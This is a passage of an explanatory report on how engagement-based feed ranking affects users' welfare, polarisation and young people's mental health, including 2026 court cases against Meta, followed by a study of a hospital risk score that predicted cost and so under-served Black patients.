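- q is the chance, after each post, that the considered self still wants to continue.
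- p is the chance that a post triggers the impulse to see one more. Kleinberg and his co-authors call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. At first the considered self gains v − W from each post, for an average of 1/(1 − q) posts. Then it has had enough, but the user keeps scrolling until a post fails to trigger the impulse, which takes p/(1 − p) further posts on average and costs W each time. Adding the two phases together gives:

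posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table applies these formulas to a feed with v = 3 and W = 1.

| Feed | p | q | Posts viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish posts | 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| Posts that stay interesting for longer | 0 | 0.929 | about 14 | about 28 |

Both changes nearly triple the length of a session, but one removes most of the benefit and the other nearly triples it. The platform records how many posts a user views but has no direct measure of their value, so it cannot use behaviour within the session to distinguish the two changes. If the platform keeps raising p, engagement grows until p reaches about 0.91, where the visit is worth nothing. Beyond that point, the considered self stops opening the app. The model therefore explains why some heavy users suddenly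 delete their accounts.

Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that the platform wants only to make its users happy. The harm appears even without a profit motive, which counts against the view that ownership explains all of it. But we cannot tell from the model whether real feeds are more like crisps or salad. In another example, the more a post makes users want to keep scrolling, the more they enjoy it, and engagement and welfare rise together at first and then diverge.

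One field experiment suggests that hostile posts sometimes keep people on social media for longer. One of the researchers writes in ProMarket, an online publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, that they asked 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube to install a browser extension for six weeks in 2022. For a random group, the extension hid posts and comments that a classifier rated as toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Those users spent about 9% less time on Facebook each day, and a combined index of engagement across the three platforms fell by 0.054 standard deviations.

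That result alone could mean that people enjoy toxic posts. The team therefore ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people and asked how much money they would want for reading similar posts later. Greater toxicity made people 18% more likely to open the comments, but its effect on the amount they asked for was mixed. Some toxic posts drew more attention even though they left people worse off.

### What the ranking changes in the feed

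Milli and her colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based timeline with a chronological one in February 2023. They recruited 806 US users and collected the first ten tweets that Twitter would have shown each person, along with the ten most recent from accounts that person followed. Each participant then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

The tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose expressed 0.47 standard deviations (SD) more anger and 0.24 SD more animosity towards the other political side. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. After reading the algorithm's choices, people felt slightly worse about their political opponents (0.17 SD), and they also felt both angrier and happier.

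The team also asked whether participants wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection, by 0.06 SD, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 SD. The sceptics' argument that algorithms reflect demand is therefore incomplete. The algorithm did match how people behaved, since Twitter's own tests had found that it made them spend more time on the site, but its choice of political tweets did not match what people said they wanted.

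The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they rated tweets one at a time, which is not how people normally read a feed. The team also couldn't change Twitter's algorithm, so features other than engagement prediction may have contributed to the difference.

In a study published in *Nature* in 2026, William Brady of Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management and his colleagues avoided that last problem by building their own algorithms on Bluesky, which allows custom feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, they randomly gave each of 2,000 users an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed or a "diversified" feed that reduced the prominence of the most prolific and toxic accounts. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement-based feed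 increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives a figure of 57.3% for political posts after the election, so the 80% may apply only to outrage.

The researchers wrote the ranking themselves, so this experiment is the best evidence that optimising engagement, rather than some other feature of a commercial product, puts more hostile material in a feed. People with that feed also came to overestimate how much their network disliked the other party. They became worse at judging how acceptable others found toxic posts, although the university's two accounts differ on whether they overestimated or underestimated it. Their own posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. Bluesky's users lean left, and the experiment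 took place during an unusually tense period.

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, found a similar pattern on X (formerly Twitter). They ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days in November 2024, each controlled by a language model playing a fixed character, and every account browsed both of X's feeds. The algorithmic feed contained 39% more toxic posts and 32% more polarising posts than the chronological one. Toxic posts made up 3.9% of the chronological feed and about 5.4% of the algorithmic one. Both shares are low, which fits the sceptics' finding that most people see little of the worst material, even though the ranking increases it.

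Results for X may also become outdated quickly. After the Stanford-led study of outrage on X appeared in August 2026, the company's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said X had adjusted its algorithm and now recommended about a tenth as much of this material, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026).

### Whether opinions change too

The best-known experiments on opinions found that changing people's feeds had no detectable effect on polarisation or other political attitudes. Around the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta changed the feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users, and they published the main results in 2023. They gave some people a chronological feed, removed reshared posts for others and reduced posts from like-minded sources for a third group. The chronological feed did considerably change the political content that people saw, and it reduced the time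 they spent on the platforms.

Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from this. Germano and his co-authors point out that the trials were short and changed the feeds of only a small share of users, whereas the 2018 change reached everyone at once. In their Italian data, the shift towards extreme positions appeared only from the third month. Critics writing in *Science* in 2024 also objected that Facebook had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary algorithmic feed in the trial may have been milder than usual. Both objections make the null result less general than it first appeared, but neither shows that the feeds changed opinions.

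Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) offered a further explanation in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, which is that turning an algorithm off may not undo the effects of turning it on. In the summer of 2023, without the company's help, they randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. About a quarter had been on the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching in each direction.

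Among people who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed, views on policy and current events moved 0.12 SD in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21), enough to move someone from the median to about the 55th percentile. On individual questions, these users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched the algorithm off showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected party identification, affective polarisation or wellbeing.

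The accounts people followed partly explain the difference. Those who turned the algorithm on began following more accounts run by conservative activists, whose posts would also appear in a chronological feed. By the end, these users' chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. If this also happens on Facebook, a trial that only turns the algorithm off would miss the effect.

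This explanation is plausible but unproven. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, better educated and more interested in news than the rest. The researchers got the same result after adjusting for such differences, but they acknowledge that the groups may also have differed in ways they did not measure, such as a desire for control. The main finding comes from the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, and nobody has yet run the equivalent test on Facebook.

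Other teams have kept the platform's algorithm and changed how much of one kind of content people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a language model to find posts on X that expressed several attitudes such as partisan hostility, distrust or support for undemocratic practices. Such posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw. Over seven days in the summer of 2024, a browser extension moved these posts down the feed for some of the 1,256 participants and added more of them for others.

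People who saw 91% fewer of these posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale, while those who saw 23% more felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero. The team calculated that each shift equals about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity. Anger and sadness also changed while people were scrolling, but those changes had disappeared by the final survey.

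*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger and longer test. For six months, 9,386 people used an extension that gave them either the normal ranking or one of five alternatives on Facebook, Reddit and X. The alternatives promoted constructive posts, posts likely to appeal to both parties or reliable news. Together they reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 SD, which included a fall of about 1.5 degrees in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. The team found no effect on wellbeing, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence. A platform that adopted these rankings might see a larger effect, because the extension worked only on desktop computers and most people use social media on their phones.

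Experiments by Piccardi's and Stray's teams show that a feed's content can affect how people feel about their opponents, and those by Brady's and Milli's teams show that engagement-based ranking increases hostile content. Gauthier and colleagues tested on X whether such ranking makes people more hostile, and found no effect on affective polarisation. One possible reason is that the hostile posts in Piccardi's study drew no more engagement than moderate political posts did, so ranking by engagement may increase them only by increasing political content in general. The experiment with hidden posts is evidence against this explanation, because toxicity did hold people's attention there. Engagement-based ranking probably has a small effect on hostility where it greatly changes the amount of hostile material, but a large effect remains unproven.

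### Effects on what people post

Trials on individual users can miss wider effects of ranking, including its effect on the people who write posts. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that these people learn from ranking what will spread, which gradually changes the material available to everyone.

The evidence that ranking by engagement changes what people post is mixed. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four experiments with 7,295 people on a simulated platform. Engagement-based ranking led participants to overestimate how common moral and emotional political posts were, which made them more inclined to post such things themselves. In the experiment that hid toxic posts, people who saw less toxicity wrote less toxic posts. But when Brady and his colleagues observed real behaviour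 for eight weeks, they found no significant change in what their participants posted.

*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to chronological feeds for all users. Engagement fell by an average of 1.5 retweets per user, although it rose in about a third of the months, and the debate became less segregated into camps. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which rankings that were both personalised and based on engagement increased the audience's polarisation and its consumption of extreme material.

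### Extreme content on YouTube

Studies summarised by Milli and colleagues found that people often reached extremist YouTube channels through links on other websites or through channels they already subscribed to, which suggests that many of them were looking for such material. Before these studies, researchers and journalists had suspected for several years that YouTube's recommendations led ordinary viewers step by step towards extremist videos. Gauthier and colleagues also describe the research on YouTube and Google's search engine as finding little evidence that algorithms enclose people in filter bubbles.

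Studies that count every visit through a subscription as the viewer's own choice could underestimate the influence of YouTube's recommendations, because the algorithm may have introduced the viewer to that channel months earlier, as X's algorithm introduced users to conservative activists. This objection does not apply to visits from other websites. The claim that YouTube routinely turns moderate viewers into extremists has little support, and the evidence is a problem for Stuart Russell's account, in which feeds push people to extremes to make them more predictable.

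### Where X's political tilt comes from

The shift in opinion on X is the clearest case of a feed changing political views, but optimising a proxy may not have caused it. X's algorithm could favour conservative posts because they attract more engagement. It could also favour them because the company, which Elon Musk bought in 2022, prefers them or has adopted other rules that happen to benefit them.

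Some evidence fits the first explanation. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly six times as many likes as those in the chronological feed, as one would expect if the system selects for engagement. Gauthier and colleagues also cite research showing that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, long before Musk's purchase, so his ownership alone cannot explain the tilt.

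Other findings are harder to explain by engagement. Morosini and colleagues found that the algorithmic feed increased right-leaning posts by 22% for left-leaning accounts and by 25% for right-leaning ones. It did not increase left-leaning posts for either group, and reduced them by 17% for right-leaning accounts. They argue that this pattern fits a general rightward tilt better than personalisation, which would have promoted left-leaning posts to left-leaning accounts. In Gauthier's data, posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed, which could reflect low engagement or a decision to demote them.

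Optimising for engagement could still explain a general tilt. If right-leaning posts provoke replies from opponents as well as supporters, a system that rewards replies will show them to both. Toxic posts, which increased by 80% for left-leaning accounts and not at all for right-leaning ones, may be an example. Settling the question would require changing X's weights alone and seeing whether the tilt disappeared. Until then, the shift of 0.12 SD is good evidence that a feed can influence opinion, but only weak evidence that optimising engagement was the reason.

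### Ranking by what users say they want

One possible remedy is to rank posts by what users say they want to see. To simulate this, Milli and colleagues took the roughly twenty tweets each participant had rated and kept the ten that person most wanted to see. The tweets in the resulting timeline were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in Twitter's, and they made readers happier.

Ranking tweets by what readers said they wanted might also show them fewer opposing views, because the timeline became less partisan mainly by dropping tweets from the other political side. The timeline contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards opponents. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more from their own side. The researchers chose from only twenty tweets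 per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement, so a platform choosing from millions of posts might get a different result.

Platforms also have far less information about stated preferences than about clicks, because few people answer surveys or press a "not interested" button. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) propose letting users set the importance of broad values, drawn from a standard psychological theory. A language model then finds posts that express those values and moves them up or down the feed. This needs fewer answers from each person, but a value that someone endorses in the abstract is still a proxy for what that person would be glad to have read.

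Whether people enjoy alternatives to engagement ranking depends on the design. Users of Brady's diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than users of the engagement-based feed did. In Stray and colleagues' study, people with the alternative rankings reported slightly worse experiences (0.038 SD), mainly because of two designs that added news or posts challenging political stereotypes. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experience.

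The cost to companies is also uncertain. Hiding toxic posts reduced the time people spent on Facebook and the number of advertisements they saw. The alternative rankings in the six-month trial cut use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and Reddit by 0.2, but raised use of X by 0.32. X's own ranking evidently did not maximise use, so at least one platform could have reduced polarisation a little without reducing the time people spent on it.

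## Do engagement-driven platforms harm young people?

The experiments that changed adults' feeds found no clear effect on their wellbeing. The claim that platforms harm children has had the most success in American courts, where two juries found against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on consecutive days in March 2026. Social media probably does harm some young people, and a minority of them badly. There is much less evidence that ranking posts by engagement causes this harm, because platforms combine it with notifications, endless scrolling, visible like counts and contact with strangers.

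### The Los Angeles verdict

The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as KGM, sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat's owner, Snap. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial (Engadget, *Jury rules against Meta and YouTube in social media addiction case*). KGM testified that she began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine and became addicted. By 13, she had depression, social phobia and body dysmorphic disorder (a distressing preoccupation with flaws in one's appearance), and was harming herself (Madhyamam, *Jury holds Meta, YouTube liable for addictive designs harming teen user*). She claimed that addiction had made her mental health worse, not that it had caused all her problems (Newsday, 2026). Her case centred on design features such as autoplay, which starts the next video automatically, and feeds that never end (IBTimes UK, *Meta and YouTube Found Liable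 in Social Media Addiction Trial*, 2026).

After more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury decided on 25 March that both companies had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms and had failed to warn of the risks. Ten of the twelve jurors agreed that the designs were a substantial factor in KGM's harm. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70% and YouTube for 30%. Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports a further $2.1 million in punitive damages against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube.

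Google, which owns YouTube, replied that the case was based on a misunderstanding of YouTube, which it called a "responsibly built streaming platform" (Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026)). In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026)). Both companies appealed in July, Meta first (Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026)) and then YouTube (ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026)).

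In an American civil case, the plaintiff usually has to show only that a claim is more likely true than false, whereas a criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. The jurors had to find that the platforms were a substantial factor in KGM's illness, not necessarily the main cause. Under California law, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would say contributed more than trivially to the harm. Punitive damages require clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, but that stricter standard applies to the companies' conduct, not to what made her ill.

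The verdict establishes liability to one person and does not measure the average effect on a population, even if the jury was right on every point. Courts use such test cases, called bellwethers, to learn how similar claims might fare, and this one could influence thousands of others (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026, *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*). The plaintiffs are not a random sample of young users, since people who came to no harm have no reason to sue.

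### New Mexico's case

On 24 March a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had violated New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, 75,000 times. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million, according to a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice. The 75,000 figure is the number of breaches of the law, not the number of children injured. PBS News reports that state investigators created accounts posing as children and documented the sexual solicitations they received. Much of the case therefore concerned predators and what Meta had told the public about safety.

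A second phase ran without a jury from 4 to 22 May (First Judicial District Court of New Mexico, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026). On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as its health or safety. He called them a "significant contributing cause" of a teenage mental health crisis (quoted in Hendrix, *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, 2026). The court ordered Meta to establish a $567 million fund to pay for treatment, screening and prevention over five years.

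Unlike the Los Angeles jury, Biedscheid considered harm to a whole population. The state's expert, Zachary Ward, used a survey of young people in New Mexico to estimate this harm. According to PPC Land (2026), an advertising trade publication, he estimated that one in ten children aged 11 to 17 had at least one mental health concern that they would not have had without social media. These children made up 21% of all those with a concern. These figures imply that about 48% of children had a concern and that about 38% would have had one even without social media. For individual problems, the share of cases he attributed to social media ranged from 15% for sleep deprivation to 40% for disordered eating among middle-school pupils.

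Epidemiologists call such a percentage an attributable fraction. When nearly everyone is exposed, the formula is:

attributable fraction = 1 − 1/RR

RR, the relative risk, is the risk with exposure divided by the risk without it. A fraction of 21% corresponds to an RR of about 1.27. The formula is correct only if social media causes the whole difference in risk. If unhappy children go online more, or if trouble at home leads to both heavy use and depression, the fraction will be too high. Meta's expert, Justin McCrary, criticised Ward's analysis, but the judge found McCrary's own presentation of the data incomplete and accepted Ward's figures. Ward's figures cover social media in general, so they do not show how much of the harm came from Meta or, more specifically, from its ranking.

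The judge also acknowledged that social media gives young people connection, education and support, and that TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat contribute to the same harms. As Overturned's *Meta to Make Platform Changes and Pay Nearly $1 Billion* explains, he applied the logic of the "eggshell plaintiff" rule, under which a defendant is responsible for the full injury even if the victim was unusually fragile. The law can therefore hold a company liable for a product that seriously harms a few vulnerable users, even if it has little effect on most.

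### Settlements and rulings since August

A federal trial of claims by state attorneys general opened in California on 18 August. Eight days later, Meta agreed to pay up to $17 billion over ten years, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026), issued on behalf of a coalition of 51 attorneys general. Roughly 30% of the money depends on TikTok and YouTube accepting matching restrictions and making their own payments, according to the privacy organisation EPIC. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers doubted that they would and asked how the limits would protect teenagers whose parents cannot or will not monitor their accounts, but she entered the judgment the same day (Daily Journal). A separate agreement with Texas brings the possible total to about $18 billion, according to the American Enterprise Institute's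 *Meta’s Multistate Settlement over Alleged Harm to Minors and Deception* (2026).

The New Mexico order and the settlement with the states treat the various features of the platforms differently:

| Feature | New Mexico order, users under 18 | Settlement with the states, users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement-based ranking | No change | Optional chronological feed, which parents can make the default |
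| Autoplay | No change | Users can turn it off, and parents can require this |
| Notifications | None overnight or in school hours, with exceptions for messages from contacts and urgent alerts | None overnight or in school hours by default |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent allows them | Hidden |
| Time | At most 90 hours a month | Two hours a day unless a parent lifts the limit |

Biedscheid found that Meta had intentionally used content recommendations, endless scrolling, autoplay and notifications (Volack and Zahn (2026), in *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court*). He did not order Meta to change its ranking, but he did not find the ranking harmless either. He considered the state's proposals too vague to enforce, and thought that an order to change how Meta displays content would probably violate the constitutional protection of speech and Section 230, a federal law that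 shields platforms from liability for what other people post. He left endless scrolling and autoplay to legislators because the whole industry uses them.

Other authorities have been more willing to act on ranking. Meta (2025) challenged California's limits on personalised feeds for teenagers, arguing that choosing and arranging posts is protected speech. On 5 August 2026, a federal judge in California found that algorithmic feeds served to minors are not protected speech. The previous month, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram break EU law through addictive design, and named recommender systems among the causes.

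A second Los Angeles trial, with two plaintiffs suing Meta and Snap, reached jury selection on 28 October (CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial* (2026)). Meta settled two days later, and Snap settled with both plaintiffs on 2 November, which ended the trial (Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*). The settlements are not evidence of harm, because a company may settle to avoid the cost and risk of a trial even if it would have won.

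### What happens when people use social media less

The scientific premise of the verdicts is disputed. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) argues that experts have repeatedly called that premise wrong. The sceptics' best evidence is large studies that find small average effects.

In one of the largest experiments, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues, working with Meta, studied 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US election. They paid some people to deactivate their accounts for six weeks and compared them with people who deactivated for only one. An index of happiness, depression and anxiety improved by 0.060 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.041 among those who left Instagram. Both effects are very small. The participants were adults, but the Instagram effect came mainly from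 women under 25, which suggests that teenage girls might benefit more than the average user.

The psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 social media experiments in a 2024 review and found an average effect of 0.088 SD, which he could not distinguish from zero. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who argue that social media has caused much of the rise in teenage mental illness, objected that the review mixed breaks from social media of a day or a week with longer ones. People who stop a compulsive habit may feel worse at first, so short breaks could hide a later improvement. The objection is fair, but regrouping the studies after seeing their results makes it easier to find a favourable pattern.

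Trials that recruit distressed young people look more promising. Christopher Davis and Gary Goldfield studied 220 people aged 17 to 25 with symptoms of emotional distress, and asked some of them to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. Depression and anxiety fell more in this group than among those who used social media as usual. However, the participants knew which group they were in, and some may have reported feeling better because they expected to.

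Long-term studies follow the same children for years, so researchers can check whether heavier social media use comes before low mood or after it. Amy Orben, Tobias Dienlin and Andrew Przybylski analysed eight years of data on 12,672 British adolescents and found tiny links in both directions between social media use and life satisfaction. A 2025 study by Jason Nagata and colleagues followed 11,876 American children from the age of nine or ten. When a child's use rose above that child's own average, depressive symptoms tended to be slightly higher a year later (coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09 in successive years), but higher symptoms did not predict heavier use later. This counts against the idea that unhappy children simply go online more, though something else, such as a falling-out with friends, could still have changed both.

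Orben and Przybylski had also found, across surveys of 355,358 adolescents, that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing. Jean Twenge, a psychologist who later testified in the New Mexico case, replied with Haidt and others that this figure combined social media with television and games, and girls with boys, which would dilute a strong effect on girls. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level.

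### Small averages and the court's estimate

The court's estimate is much larger than the experiments suggest. If symptoms follow a bell curve, raising the share of children with a concern from 38% to 48% requires a shift in average symptoms of about 0.25 SD. A shift of 0.06 SD, as in the Facebook trial, would raise the share by only about two percentage points.

The trial results and Ward's figure could both be accurate. In the trials, adults gave up one platform for a few weeks while their friends stayed on it, whereas Ward compared today's New Mexico with a place where children had never had social media. If a platform harms teenagers by replacing the time they used to spend together, one person who leaves gains little because their friends are still online. But nobody has measured the size of this group-wide effect, and Ward's figure may be too high for the reasons given earlier.

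The small average effect may also come from large effects on a few people, such as an improvement of 0.6 SD for a tenth of Facebook users and none for the rest. Ine Beyens and colleagues looked for differences between people by questioning 63 Dutch adolescents several times a day for a week. After browsing social media, 46% tended to feel better, 10% tended to feel worse and the rest felt about the same. The sample was very small and the study measured passing moods, so it supports the idea of a vulnerable minority but does not show that these people become ill. Davis and Goldfield's trial is better evidence because they decided in advance who was vulnerable.

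### The companies' own research

Court cases have revealed a good deal of unpublished Meta research. According to filings that Reuters reported in November 2025, a 2020 study by Meta and the survey firm Nielsen found that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta ended the project and has since called its method flawed. The finding is consistent with the outside trials, but the break lasted only a week and participants knew they were taking it.

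A 2022 presentation on late-night use, produced in the New Mexico trial, reported that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram weekly showed behaviours associated with problematic use. These behaviours do not amount to a diagnosis, and the presentation does not establish that Instagram caused them. A 2020 presentation, also produced in the trial, described approval and acceptance as "huge rewards for teens" and linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time on the app. Damon McCoy, an expert on the systems that keep platforms safe, testified that people inside Meta regarded autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "dark patterns and addictive-like designs".

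These documents are better evidence of what Meta's staff knew than of how much harm occurred. They lend some support to the view that owners are at fault, because they show that employees had identified features that increased use, and that some employees thought these features manipulative. Evidence that managers rejected a workable fix to protect revenue would be stronger support, but the documents do not establish whether this happened.

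### How much of the harm comes from ranking

Most of the features in these cases can work without a trained AI model choosing what the user sees, though they may all serve the company's aim of raising engagement. An endless feed can show posts in chronological order, a fixed rule can send a notification for every like, and a like count is a simple total.

The economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin compared American colleges that got Facebook at different times between 2004 and 2006. Its arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by 0.085 SD, about as much as the deactivation trials would predict, and the evidence suggested that comparing themselves unfavourably with others harmed students. Engagement-based ranking cannot have caused this, because Facebook did not introduce its News Feed until September 2006. Social comparison evidently does harm without such ranking,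 although a ranked feed that promotes the most admired photographs could make it worse.

The most direct evidence on ranking comes from adults. Switching X's algorithm on or off did not measurably change people's wellbeing, and neither did six months of alternative rankings on three platforms. Ranking could still do harm indirectly by keeping people online longer. In Meta's 2020 experiments, people spent less time on the platforms when given a chronological feed. Teenagers who spend longer online may sleep less. Stocktonia notes that Instagram replaced its chronological feed with a ranked one in 2016, but the change applied to everyone, so researchers have no comparison group.

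AI recommendations may also contribute to contact between young people and strangers. Meta's People You May Know feature recommends accounts to connect with, and an internal test in June 2019 found that 26% of the people it recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. In an internal chat the following year, someone said the feature was responsible for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules. If Meta selected these suggestions by how likely people were to connect, the system was optimising a proxy that ignored who received them and why they might want to connect. This would be a clearer failure of the proxy than anything shown for the main feed. As a remedy, the New Mexico order bans recommending any under-18 account to an adult who is not already connected to it.

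### Who is harmed, and compared with what

No one has a reliable count of the young people harmed. Three estimates are similar in size but measure different things. Meta's 18.3% is for compulsive behaviour, Ward's one in ten is for extra cases of mental health problems, and the Dutch study's 10% is for passing low moods. They make it plausible that a sizeable minority is affected, but they don't establish how large it is. The severity also varies widely. KGM described years of serious illness, and sexual exploitation can be worse still, while the average change in the trials was too small for most people to notice.

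Optimising for engagement probably causes some of that harm, but no one has measured how much. Engagement-based ranking increases time spent on a platform, and longer use predicts slightly more depression in some long-term studies, but both links are weak and no trial has tested them together in children. A platform could do so by giving some teenagers a chronological feed, leaving their notifications, like counts and time limits unchanged, and measuring sleep and depression a year later. The settlement makes such a feed available, but families choose whether to use it, and those who do may differ in other ways from those who do not.

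Ward's estimate compares current use with no social media at all, but Scientific American cites evidence that young people who use it in moderation report higher wellbeing than those who never use it. This may be because moderate users have more friends or calmer homes, but if moderate use itself improves wellbeing, shorter hours or a different feed would be better than a ban for many young people. Australia has barred under-16s from the main social media platforms since December 2025. The results should help to show what happens when a whole age group leaves together, which the trials of individuals could not. They will not isolate the effect of ranking, because a ban removes every feature at once.

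## Health-care scores that predicted cost instead of illness

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial risk score that helped hospitals choose patients for extra care. At the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients. The team had the score's inputs, outputs and objective, which vendors usually keep secret, so they could trace the gap to its source. The score was meant to measure illness but was designed to predict cost. The study came close to an experiment that no outside researcher has been able to run on social media, changing only a platform's objective and observing the effect on teenagers.

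### What the score was for

Many American hospitals and insurers run "high-risk care management" programmes for people with complicated health problems. Enrolled patients get extra primary-care appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use scores to decide who should have them. By industry estimates, American health systems apply scores like these to roughly 200 million people a year.

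The researchers studied primary-care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The software used a patient's insurance claims from one year, including diagnoses, medicines and spending, to predict the patient's total medical costs in the next. It did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile for the programme. For patients above the 55th, it sent their doctors background information and asked whether the programme would help.

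Predicting cost seemed reasonable because the programme was partly meant to save money and sicker people generally cost more to treat. Ziad Obermeyer said in Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* that cost is an efficient summary of someone's needs and is available in many datasets without any cleaning.

### The gap in health

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Clinical measurements also showed that Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function and more anaemia than White patients with the same score, so the gap was not just a result of how doctors recorded diagnoses.

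To see how much this affected selection, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer choice. They compared a White patient just above the threshold with a Black patient just below it, swapped them if the Black patient was sicker, and repeated this until the next pair were equally ill. The Black share of patients put forward automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. No real score is likely to raise it that much, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance.

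### Two equally ill patients

Care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, although all of them had insurance. The researchers suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, and that discrimination and mistrust of doctors also reduce the care people receive. Black patients also had less spending on specialists and surgery, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

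Suppose patients A and B each have four chronic illnesses and need the same care next year. A sees specialists regularly and will cost $10,000. B struggles to get appointments and will cost $8,199, which is $1,801 less. A programme that accepts everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000 would take A and turn B away, even if it predicted both costs perfectly.

B could match A's score only by being sicker. The difference follows from a simple formula:

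extra illnesses needed for the same score = spending gap / yearly cost of one more illness

If each additional illness adds $1,000 a year, B needs about 1.8 more illnesses. The formula does not include prediction error, so more data or a better model will not close the gap.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) treat this as a general mechanism in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. They argue that an algorithm trained on a badly measured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it more widely, and that this bias is harder to detect than other kinds. It can arise wherever the recorded variable reflects how institutions treated people as well as what they needed or did.

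Cost was a poor target from the start because Black patients received less care for the same needs, as researchers had known for at least two decades.

### Why checks of accuracy missed the problem

The score predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. It would therefore have appeared fair under the usual test for racial bias, which checks whether predictions are equally accurate for each group. Among patients with the median score, later costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. Among those in the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

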